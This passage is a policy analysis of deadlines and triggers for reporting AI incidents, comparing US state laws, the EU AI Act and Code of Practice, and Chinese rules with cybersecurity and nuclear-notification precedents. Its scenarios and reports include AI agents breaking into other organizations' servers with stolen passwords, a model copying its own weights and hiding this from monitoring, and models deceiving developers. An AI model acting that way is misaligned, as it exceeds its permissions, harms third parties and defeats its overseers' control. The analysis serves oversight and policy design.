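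One page would be enough for a report in any of the three states. Each requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and the reporting forms must also cover whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they don't have to. New York and Illinois also require large developers to name three points of contact, which should help officials with questions reach someone.

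Every frontier developer must report, but only "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to. The fine for a first violation is capped at $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Bad publicity is likely to worry the company more, if the failure to report becomes known.

None of the three laws sets a deadline for the authority to act. Officials must review the reports and may send them to other parts of government, but they have no duty to warn other developers or the company whose server an agent has entered. California's legislature nevertheless wrote that timely reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". The equivalent passage in New York's bill mentions only monitoring.

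New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and its reporting section takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed its law on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Evidence on how the laws work will arrive slowly. California must produce annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) on how to put California's law into practice, says the state must still decide, among other things, how to sort incident information, and will need to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

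### Europe's two sets of deadlines

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education and migration among the high-risk fields. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition of a serious incident, which closely resembles the OECD's. The two-day deadline for critical infrastructure applies only to "serious and irreversible" disruption, and a provider may not be able to tell that soon whether a disruption qualifies.

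Article 73 includes requirements that the American laws do not. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report and must notify the Commission immediately. A provider may send an incomplete report first but must follow it with a complete one. The provider must also inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that providers in sectors with equivalent reporting rules use Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights.

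It is doubtful whether Article 73 binds anyone today. The AI Omnibus, which amends the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, less than a week before most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. It delayed those duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas). The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not formally apply to it. But the first section of Chapter III contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, it is hard to see which providers Article 73 could cover.

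That delay does not affect Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Code of Practice defines "undue delay" as a specific number of days. After the initial report, it calls for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

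The Code's five-day tier covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights or the model copying them out by itself, even if no one is injured. That makes it the most useful provision in any of these texts for learning about an incident early. Its legal basis is weaker than it looks, because the Act defines a serious incident by a list of harms that does not include the theft of weights. A developer that had not signed the Code could argue that it owed no report until some harm followed.

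The difference between the European and American triggers has already mattered once. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified the European authorities after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, while Californian officials said the breach did not meet their state's threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that European law required a report of that breach but may not require one for future incidents.

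### Washington

In October 2026, the White House's AI task force demanded immediate disclosure, which is faster than any state requires, but no statute backs the demand. Representative Nathaniel Moran's draft bill would give developers seven days to report, a shorter deadline than California's ordinary one but longer than those in New York and Illinois.

California, New York and Illinois each let a developer comply with federal rules instead of the state's own, if the state has designated the federal rules as substantially equivalent or stricter. A seven-day federal rule would be unlikely to qualify in New York or Illinois. It might qualify in California if it also had a 24-hour provision for imminent danger. Congress could also override all three state laws, and a seven-day rule would then give developers more time to report in New York and Illinois.

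Federal guidance, like federal law, can qualify. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are voluntary, but their definitions of a control incident and a near miss could be useful to a legislature because neither requires anyone to be hurt. A state that wanted reports of agents escaping their test environments could use these definitions, though it would have to decide which uninstructed actions are "significant".

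### China and the middle powers

China's deadlines are much shorter, but they belong to its cybersecurity rules. National measures in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a cyber incident graded "relatively major" or higher to the provincial cyberspace office. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The measures also allow leniency for an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time, a limited form of safe harbor. An AI service falls under these rules because it runs on a network, so an AI failure that does not look like a network or data incident may not be covered. A separate emergency practice guide for generative AI, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, sorts incidents by type and severity and describes how to respond, but it does not create a legal duty.

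Other jurisdictions require much less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examines places that have no frontier developer of their own but still influence how others use and regulate AI, and it records missing provisions as well as existing ones. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of its four subjects, one of which is serious-incident reporting, but only 22% of the provisions it found are in binding law. Existing reporting duties tend to come from older regimes and apply to companies that use AI, such as supervised firms and online platforms, rather than those that build the models. Such a government might learn that a bank's AI system had failed without hearing from the developer about the underlying model.

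Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Such a survey would miss confidential arrangements, but a company that has to report within a day needs to know that the channel exists.

### A short deadline behind a rare trigger

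The agent in the hospital example used a stolen password to log in to another company's server. If its developer were in Illinois and the law were already in force, the 72-hour reporting period would not have started on Friday, when the security staff believed that the agent was responsible, and Monday's telephone call would have been voluntary. Nobody had been injured, nobody had stolen the model's weights, and so far as anyone knew, the agent had not deceived its developer.

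Legislators have reasonable grounds for requiring harm to occur before an incident must be reported. A death is easier to establish than a dangerous tendency, and a narrow definition limits the trivial reports that critics fear would overwhelm the authority. It also gives companies some certainty about when they are breaking the law. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, although the computing threshold already exempts most of them.

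The definition does not suit the stated purpose. The same legislature wrote that reporting should alert authorities to "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", but a risk that has already killed someone is no longer emerging. The deception clause is the one real exception, but it applies only when the model deceives the developer, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that openly ignores its instructions and breaks into a stranger's server may meet none of these conditions.

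*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* cites a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that found further gaps in both Californian and European law. Neither counts related incidents together when each is too small to report, requires reports of near misses, or lets an incident be escalated because its harm would be irreversible. The first gap could matter a great deal for agents. If the same model entered 40 companies' servers and did a little damage in each, its developer could assess 40 minor events separately and never report what they had in common.

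A shorter deadline does not bring an earlier report if the clock starts later. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw in a model, and 60 days later the flaw injures someone and the developer learns of the injury that day. A 72-hour rule that starts with the injury would require a report to the authority by day 63, while a 15-day rule that starts with the discovery of the flaw would require one by day 15.

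### One theft of model weights

In a hypothetical case, a large developer has trained a frontier model in California, offers it in New York, Illinois and the European Union, and has signed the Code of Practice. At 5 p.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, its security staff conclude that an intruder has copied the model's weights. They do not know who the intruder is and are not aware of any injury.

Four weeks later, at 5 p.m. on Monday, March 1, the developer learns that criminals used the stolen copy in an attack on a hospital and that a patient died.

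| Rule | After the theft on February 1 | After the developer learns of the death on March 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | No duty to report | Office of Emergency Services by March 16 |
| New York | No duty to report | Office in the Department of Financial Services by 5 p.m. on March 4 |
| Illinois | No duty to report | Emergency management agency and attorney general by 5 p.m. on March 4 |
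| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office by February 6 | AI Office by March 11, if earlier updates have not covered the death |
| US federal AI law | No duty to report; the White House expects immediate disclosure | No duty to report; the White House expects immediate disclosure |

The AI Office in Brussels would hear about the theft 26 days before the deadline for telling New York or Illinois, and 38 days before California's. If the patient had survived unharmed, these laws would never have entitled the states to a report of the theft. Other laws on data breaches and cybersecurity might require a notice, but they protect different things, such as customer records, which don't include model weights.

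A Chinese developer in the same position would have until 9 p.m. on the day of the theft to tell its provincial cyberspace office, if the theft counted as at least "relatively major". The grade depends partly on economic loss, so the theft of a model that was very expensive to train might well qualify.

On a literal reading, the states' 24-hour rule would not help in February, even though a thief with a powerful model could be about to cause serious harm. The rule applies to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent danger, and a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only when it results in death or injury. Even if the developer learned on February 2 that the thieves planned to attack the hospital the next day, these laws would not clearly oblige it to call anyone. Most companies would call the police anyway, but a reporting law is meant to cover those that might not.

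The answer might change if the model had copied its own weights to an outside server. If it hid the copying from its developer's monitoring, the deception clause could apply, and the developer would then have to report to New York and Illinois by 5 p.m. on February 4. The copying might also qualify on the basis of property loss, because evading a developer's control is a listed form of catastrophic risk, the California and New York statutes count intangible property, and the weights might be worth more than $1 billion. But the developer could reply that it lost nothing because it still has its own copy. This argument would not cover theft by a person, because the model itself must evade the developer's control.

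The result is peculiar because a foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy of a frontier model could be at least as dangerous as a model that had copied itself. The authorities would also have more to gain from an early report of a theft, since police and intelligence agencies already trace human thieves. California's legislature seems to have partly noticed the problem. The law's whistleblower section defines the same term to include weight thefts that result in "damage to, or loss of, property". That wider definition helps determine which employees have protection, but it does not widen the developer's duty to report.

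### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief responds to that summer's incidents, several of which became public only because companies, their victims or government testers chose to disclose them. Most of its seven recommendations address gaps in the texts above.

1. **Make near misses reportable.** The three states currently require this only for some cases of deception.
2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** The states' definition does not exclude internal use. It does exempt deception during tests designed to elicit it, and a model that has not yet passed 10^26 operations in training is arguably not a frontier model.
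3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** State officials only have to review what they receive, and Article 73 relies on the provider to investigate itself.
4. **Require more reliable attribution of agents.** A company that finds an unknown agent in its server needs to know which developer to call.
5. **Specify what data developers must preserve.** The states make developers keep unredacted copies of documents they publish, but the reporting sections do not mention an agent's logs.
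6. **Pilot safe harbors for candid, early reports.** Keeping a report out of public records does not stop an attorney general from using it. In Illinois, every report goes directly to the attorney general, who is also the only official able to sue for the penalties.
7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.** The states offer other developers little beyond an anonymized annual summary.

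None of the seven recommendations would shorten a reporting deadline. That seems right, since the weight-theft case shows that a deadline achieves little when its trigger comes too late. The recommendations on near misses and internal use would do the most to get incidents reported sooner. The others would mainly improve what investigators learn afterwards, although better attribution would also help a victim reach the right developer quickly.

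Making every near miss reportable would bring back the problem of too many reports. A legislature could start with a short list of events that staff can recognize the day they happen and must report whether or not anyone has been hurt. The list should include theft of a frontier model's weights and an agent's unauthorized entry into another organization's systems. Such events are probably rare enough for an authority to read every report. The five-day tier in the Code of Practice already works roughly this way. A state could do the same by removing the words "that results in death or bodily injury" from the clause on weights and adding a clause on intrusions by agents.

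## Cybersecurity and the record of short reporting deadlines

Cybersecurity has had response teams since 1988 and data breach disclosure laws since 2003. Experts in different countries have used the teams to warn each other within hours, and companies have filed huge numbers of reports under the laws. Much less is known about whether a one-day deadline prevents more harm than a two-week one, because researchers have mostly measured other things.

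### From one worm to a worldwide network of teams

On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the internet. A design mistake made it keep returning to machines it had already reached, until they were too overloaded to do other work. It hit an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Within about seven hours, a friend of Morris posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the program. Few people saw the message in time, because administrators had shut down machines that would have relayed it.

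Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency funded the first CSIRT, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff answered a hotline day and night, looked for people who could fix each flaw, and published advice. Other organizations set up their own teams, but the teams had trouble working together when a second worm spread through NASA's network in October 1989. In 1990, teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST, which now has more than 700 member teams.

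The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) vets new members, keeps a directory of contacts, and maintains a set of color labels for marking how widely a warning may be shared. It has no power to give orders. A Japanese team that finds stolen Brazilian passwords on a server can call a Brazilian colleague without involving either country's foreign ministry. Most countries now have a national team that receives reports from companies at home and exchanges warnings with its counterparts abroad.

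The European Union gave its national teams a formal network in 2016. Its first big test came in May 2017, when the WannaCry worm locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The teams exchanged technical details, but a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, halted most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office later found that the health service's technology body had told hospitals in March and April to install it. The worm still disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, which had not acted on the warning.

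Under a 2025 law, the EU funds a Cybersecurity Reserve of private security firms contracted to help governments with large incidents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs it with €36 million over three years. A government that asks for help must receive an answer within 48 hours, and the EU can spend unused contract hours on testing and other preparation. The reserve is probably the closest existing model for an AI response team that has little to do in most weeks. However, if a company takes 24 hours to report an incident and the government then waits 48 hours for an answer, three days pass before anyone agrees to help.

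Police have a separate channel under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty with about 80 parties. Each party must run a contact point that is available 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Police in one country can use it to ask police in another to preserve data on a server before someone deletes it. The contact point can also give technical advice and help locate suspects.

Preserving the data is much quicker than obtaining it. The country holding the data must preserve it for at least 60 days to give the other country time to submit a formal request for legal assistance. A 2014 assessment by the treaty's committee found that such requests typically took six to 24 months. China, Russia and India have not joined the treaty.

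The treaty's contact network also exists to investigate crimes, and the treaty defines illegal access as an intentional act by a person. If an AI agent logs in to a foreign server without being told to, there may be no crime to investigate. Police could still use the network at first, before they knew that no person was responsible, but it would be a poor basis for continuing the response once they found out.

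### What the clocks require

The table lists the main cyber and data-breach deadlines. GDPR is the EU's data protection law, NIS2 covers important organizations in fields such as energy and health, and DORA covers finance. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates companies listed in the United States, and CIRCIA is the US law on incident reporting by critical infrastructure operators. The entry for the Cyber Resilience Act follows ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities via the Single Reporting* (2026).

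| Rule | Clock start | Deadlines | What the first report must contain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Awareness of a breach | 72 hours | Type of breach, rough numbers of people and records, likely consequences, countermeasures |
| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report one month later | Whether someone may have acted maliciously and whether other countries may feel the effects |
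| DORA | Classification as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness; 72 hours after the first report; final report one month later | Basic description and the thresholds the incident passed |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Awareness of an exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix, or one month after the second report for a severe incident | A short early warning, including the countries where the product is on sale |
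| India's 2022 directions | Noticing an incident or hearing of it | 6 hours | Whatever the organization knows by then |
| SEC | The company's decision that the incident is material to investors | 4 business days | A public account of the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Reasonable belief; for ransoms, payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | Description of the incident, the flaws involved and the attacker's methods |

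Several of these rules require very little information at first. A company can answer the two main questions in the NIS2 early warning without knowing how the attacker got in. India's six-hour rule lets organizations send further details later. Its list of reportable events already includes suspicious activity affecting AI systems, although it treats the AI system mainly as the target of an attack.

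Under NIS2, the CSIRT should also reply to the company within 24 hours of the early warning, where possible, and offer advice if the company asks for it. None of the American state laws on AI includes a similar provision, though it would be easy to copy. It gives companies a reason to call early and obliges the government to have someone on duty who can answer.

The SEC's rule serves investors, so its reports are public, and the deadline starts running only when the company decides that the incident is financially material, a decision it must make "without unreasonable delay". In 2024 an SEC official asked companies to stop filing reports under the rule for incidents they had not judged to be material, because investors could not tell which filings were important. In November 2023, shortly before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its own victims had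 failed to disclose the attack. A public deadline can give an attacker another way to threaten a company, which is a good reason to keep early AI reports confidential.

Most of these duties fall on the organization whose systems or data were compromised. In the hospital example, that is the supplier, which doesn't know about the login until the developer tells it. Until then, the supplier's reporting deadline doesn't start running either. Cyber law relies on the victim noticing the compromise, and an AI reporting duty would fill that gap.

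Who receives a report matters as much as how soon it is due. GDPR reports go to an authority that can fine the company, while reports under the Cyber Resilience Act go first to a response team. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviewed reporting in nine American industries, including cybersecurity, and found that few systems are designed both for learning from incidents and for punishing those responsible, since the two goals often call for opposite designs. A company will disclose more to a team that can only help it than to a prosecutor. But agencies without regulatory powers usually depend on voluntary reports, and a government that wants compulsory ones generally needs a regulator somewhere in the system.

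### Thresholds with numbers

DORA avoids much of the vagueness in AI definitions by using numbers. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, list four of its thresholds:

- the incident affects more than 10% of a service's users, or more than 100,000 clients;
- it lasts more than 24 hours;
- it affects at least two EU countries;
- it costs more than €100,000.

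For DORA's reporting deadlines to apply, an incident must affect a critical service and either pass two thresholds or involve a malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss. DORA's thresholds also include one for transactions and one for two hours of downtime in a critical service.

Suppose a bank notices a fault in its payment system at 9 a.m. on Friday and classes it as major at 3 p.m. Its first report is due by 7 p.m. that day. If it files on time, the second is due by 7 p.m. on Monday. If the bank takes longer to classify the incident, its first report is still normally due by 9 a.m. on Saturday, which limits the delay a slow committee can cause. But if the bank concludes only on Sunday that the incident is major, it has four hours from that decision to file.

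The grouping rule is more useful for AI. Incidents too small to report individually count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and jointly pass the thresholds. Financial firms must check for this every month. For example, a bank's payment app might fail in March and again in May because of the same faulty component. Each failure affects 6% of users and costs €60,000, so neither passes a threshold. Together they cost €120,000 and, if they affected different users, affected 12% of all users. The bank must then report them if the app is a critical service.

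In the earlier case of a model that enters 40 companies' servers, this rule would make the developer add up the damage. A monthly check would be too slow for an agent that can enter 40 servers in an afternoon, so an AI version of the rule would need to require continuous checks for patterns, at least for intrusions. DORA's 24-hour duration threshold would also work poorly for AI. A day-long failure is serious for a bank, but an agent could do a great deal of harm in 20 minutes.

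DORA's numerical thresholds work because banks already count clients, transactions and losses. AI developers could count the outside systems a model entered, the passwords it used and the copies of it running without permission. They would find it much harder to quantify a model's tendency to deceive, and a legislature that set a numerical threshold for it would probably be relying on something nobody can measure.

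### Deadlines still under negotiation

CIRCIA shows how long it can take to put an agreed reporting deadline into effect. Congress passed the law in March 2022. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. It then aimed for September 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The final rule reached the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). More than four years after the law passed, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

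Hardly anyone in those years objected to the 72-hour deadline itself. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies complained that the proposal covered too many of them, asked for sensitive information, and defined incidents so broadly that it would flood CISA with minor reports. CISA had estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations and produce about 210,000 reports by 2033. The draft final rule is not public, and it is unclear how much CISA has changed the proposal, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. A legislature writing an AI law can expect to settle the number of hours faster than the rest of the law.

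Companies also complain about having to report the same incident several times. In 2023 a council that Congress had created to study the problem counted 45 federal cyber reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* reports that a recent panel at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, heard that one incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Planned rules for federal contractors that hold sensitive government data would add another 72-hour deadline (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*). The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told Federal News Network (2026), in *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting CIRCIA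 into existing requirements.

The European Union has the same problem and is trying to fix it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single portal for reports under several laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarizes the principle as "report once, share many". According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, the proposal would lengthen the GDPR deadline for reporting personal data breaches from 72 to 96 hours and require reports only of breaches that pose a high risk to people. According to Alston & Bird, the other deadlines would stay the same.

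These changes are still proposals. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to replace the single EU portal with one in each country. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that they want an EU-level information point. Negotiations can't begin until the Parliament has agreed its own position, so companies still have 72 hours.

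The EU's data protection authorities supported both the longer deadline and the higher threshold, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. They receive the reports, so their support suggests that many reports filed under the current rules are of little value to them. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, argues that the mixture of timelines forces companies to file premature updates, and calls for the single portal to cover the AI Act as well. The association's members have an interest in filing fewer forms, but the regulators seem to agree with it on this point.

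### How many reports arrive, and how late

Short deadlines do produce reports. European authorities received about 89,000 breach notifications in the first year of GDPR, according to the European Commission. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 443 a day in the year to January 2026, or roughly 160,000 in total. The two counts don't cover exactly the same countries, and the increase could come from more breaches, better compliance or more cautious reporting. At the current volume, authorities have little time for each report.

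India's figures are even harder to interpret. Its national team handled about 1.40 million incidents in 2021 and 1.39 million in 2022, the year the six-hour rule took effect. The number rose to 1.59 million in 2023 and 2.04 million in 2024. These totals include problems such as exposed, badly configured systems, many of which the team learns about from sources other than company reports. A government that had only this kind of total for AI incidents would learn almost nothing about whether its deadline worked.

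Before GDPR, British companies were slow to notice and report data breaches. The security firm Redscan obtained 182 breach reports that companies had sent to the UK's data protection regulator in the year to April 2018. On average, the companies took 60 days to notice a breach and another 21 days to report it. Fewer than a quarter would have met GDPR's 72-hour deadline, which took effect in May 2018. Even with an average of three weeks between discovery and report, 93% did not state the breach's impact or did not yet know it.

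If all these companies had reported on the third day after noticing, the average time from breach to report would have fallen from 81 days to 63, a drop of about 22%. Almost all of those 63 days would still have passed before the companies noticed the breach. The sample is small and the times varied widely, with one company taking more than three years to notice. But the figures support the earlier argument for better monitoring.

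Regulators punish late reporting, sometimes after a long dispute about when the deadline period began. On December 26, 2018, a contractor for Twitter learned of a flaw that had exposed private posts. Twitter's American staff judged it reportable on January 3 but did not tell the Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for European users, until January 7. The subsidiary notified the Irish regulator the next day and argued that it had met the deadline. The regulator held that the subsidiary should have known by January 3 and fined it €450,000 in December 2020. AI developers with offices and contractors in several countries could easily have the same problem. A law can prevent some of these disputes by treating a company as knowing what its contractors and affiliates know.

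Some companies never report cyberattacks at all. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared attacks that listed American companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for disclosed attacks and 3.6% for withheld ones. They concluded that managers tend to hide the more serious attacks and to disclose when investors already suspect one. Part of the larger fall may be a reaction to the secrecy. Even so, counts of reported attacks can mislead, because the missing ones are probably worse than average.

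The Cyber Resilience Act may eventually produce better data. ENISA opened its reporting platform on September 11, 2026, the day the reporting duties began (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Manufacturers file once with a national CSIRT, which forwards the report to other countries where the product is on sale. Since each case has several dated reports, researchers could later compare how quickly companies reported with how quickly users received a fix. For now, the evidence concerns how the system works, including some practical problems. Companies have to type each report into a web form, and choosing the wrong country's CSIRT may invalidate the report. Voluntary reporting of near misses will come in a later phase.

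### What the studies measured

The best-known study of laws requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their data is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011). American states adopted these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one. They used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with data only to 2006, had found a reduction of just under 2%.

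Later work also suggests that the laws reduce identity theft, but with less certainty. Fabio Bisogni and Hadi Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, analyzed American data from 2005 to 2017 and found that the laws reduced it slightly. All these studies depend on complaints. A law that tells more people about breaches may also lead more of them to check their accounts and complain, which would hide some of the benefit.

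In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Aniket Kesari (2023) separated state breach notification laws by what they required. He compared each group of states that adopted a provision with a group built from other states with similar earlier trends. Requiring companies only to inform consumers had a small effect. Requiring them to notify a state regulator as well reduced reported identity theft by about 10%. Laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches were associated with a 4% increase in reported identity theft.

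Kesari's results are the strongest statistical support in this field for requiring reports to an authority and for limiting which incidents trigger a report. They fit the view that trivial notices make people ignore important ones. But states that require notice to a regulator may also enforce their laws more vigorously, which could explain part of the 10%. Companies might have improved their security because they feared the regulator, in which case the benefit did not come from a quick response to reports.

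None of these studies tests a 24-hour or 72-hour deadline. They compare states with and without a law or provision, and most of the state laws gave companies weeks or told them only to avoid unreasonable delay. Identity theft is also a slow harm, since a criminal can use a stolen identity number years later. Advocates of short AI deadlines need to know whether, among similar incidents, those that companies reported sooner spread to fewer victims.

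Experiments with warnings come closer to answering that. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read passwords from a server's memory. Three weeks later, in a study published as *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues randomly divided the operators of about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable into two groups. They emailed one group immediately and the other nine days later. Before the second group received its email, 39.5% of the first group had fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8% of the second. The warning therefore raised the rate of repair by almost half, even though the flaw had been in the news for weeks, but about 60% of the operators who received it had still not fixed the flaw.

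In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Frank Li and colleagues (2016) tested who should send such warnings and how. Detailed messages sent directly to the operators of vulnerable systems worked better than messages routed through national response teams. Most recipients took no action either way, and reminders didn't help. An authority that receives an AI incident report should therefore contact affected companies directly where it can, since each additional office that has to forward a warning could delay it or fail to pass it on.

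Disclosure can also prompt vendors to fix flaws sooner. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that vendors were about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw became public. Publication embarrasses vendors and alerts attackers as well as customers. A confidential report to an authority does neither, so it might not have the same effect.

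The 2020 SolarWinds breach is the most persuasive case for early reporting. That December, the security company FireEye discovered that intruders had entered its network through an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. FireEye announced this on December 13, and CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion that night. Up to 18,000 organizations had installed the update, so one victim's report gave thousands of others something specific to look for. But SolarWinds had been distributing the compromised update since March. FireEye had no general legal duty to tell the government, and Congress passed CIRCIA partly because another company might have kept quiet.

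This evidence supports passing specific warnings to people who can act on them, but it doesn't establish how many hours the deadline for a first report should be. The proposed change to GDPR won't settle that either, because it would raise the threshold for reporting while extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. Researchers would have difficulty separating the effect of the extra day from the effect of no longer reporting minor breaches.

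### Patching software and changing a model

Cybersecurity warnings work well partly because engineers everywhere can use the same identifier for a flaw. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, is listed as CVE-2014-0160 in a public catalog that began in 1999. A bank in Norway and a hospital in Chile can look up that number, check which version of the affected software they run, install the same patch, and then test whether the flaw is gone.

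A model's behavior is harder to describe this way. The agent in the hospital example might use a stolen password in one run out of 200, or only when its usual tools fail. The same model might never do it inside another company's product, where it has different instructions and permissions. If a warning named the model and version, other companies would know where to look but not whether they had a problem. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but a hundred clean test runs would not prove that the behavior had gone, and retraining might change other behavior.

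Sharing information also carries different risks for security and safety. Wei and Heim define security as protecting a system from outsiders, and safety as preventing the system from harming them. They argue that details of a security flaw can help attackers, while sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning. An AI incident can involve both, so a description that other developers need may also help criminals.

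AI problems are in some respects easier to contain than software vulnerabilities. Heartbleed lingered because many thousands of operators each had to install the patch, and most of those still vulnerable after three weeks ignored a personal warning. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or restrict its tools for every customer at once. A fast report to the developer is therefore very valuable, perhaps more so than a fast report from the developer. This advantage doesn't apply to models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

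Much of what an agent does during an intrusion is also ordinary hacking. CISA's new reporting form, which Mascellino describes, uses a standard catalog of attackers' techniques called ATT&CK so that analysts can connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. The catalog has entries for finding passwords in files and for logging in with a genuine account, and the agent in the hospital example did both. An analyst could match its actions with those of a similar agent elsewhere. But the catalog has no equally good terms for explaining why an agent that was supposed to repair a program did these things.

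A 24-hour deadline suits the part of an AI incident that resembles a cyberattack. A hospital supplier, for example, can change its password after reading a two-line message. But another developer would need the task, the tools and the logs, and probably several weeks of testing, to find out whether its own agents would do the same thing.

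## Nuclear accidents and the record of notification treaties

One 1986 treaty requires governments to warn each other about nuclear accidents, and another lets them ask each other for help. Neither treaty sets a deadline in hours or lets a team enter a country that has not invited it. The system has worked fairly well when governments wanted help but badly when they wanted to keep an accident secret, although foreign instruments have sometimes detected the accident anyway.

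### Chernobyl, hour by hour

A reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. Moscow time on Saturday, April 26, 1986, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Chernobyl Timeline*. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbors. Sweden found out two days later because a worker at one of its plants had radioactive shoes.

| Moscow time | Hours after the explosion | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
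| Sunday, 2 p.m. | 37 | Soviet authorities begin evacuating the nearest town |
| Sunday (exact time unclear) | 25 to 49 | Radiation starts to rise at some Swedish monitoring stations |
| Monday, 9:30 a.m. | 56 | The operations manager at Sweden's Forsmark plant hears about the shoes |
| Monday, noon | 59 | Sweden's radiation authority hears from Forsmark |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | 62 | Swedish researchers name Chernobyl as one of five possible sites |
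| Monday, 9 p.m. | 68 | Soviet television announces the accident |

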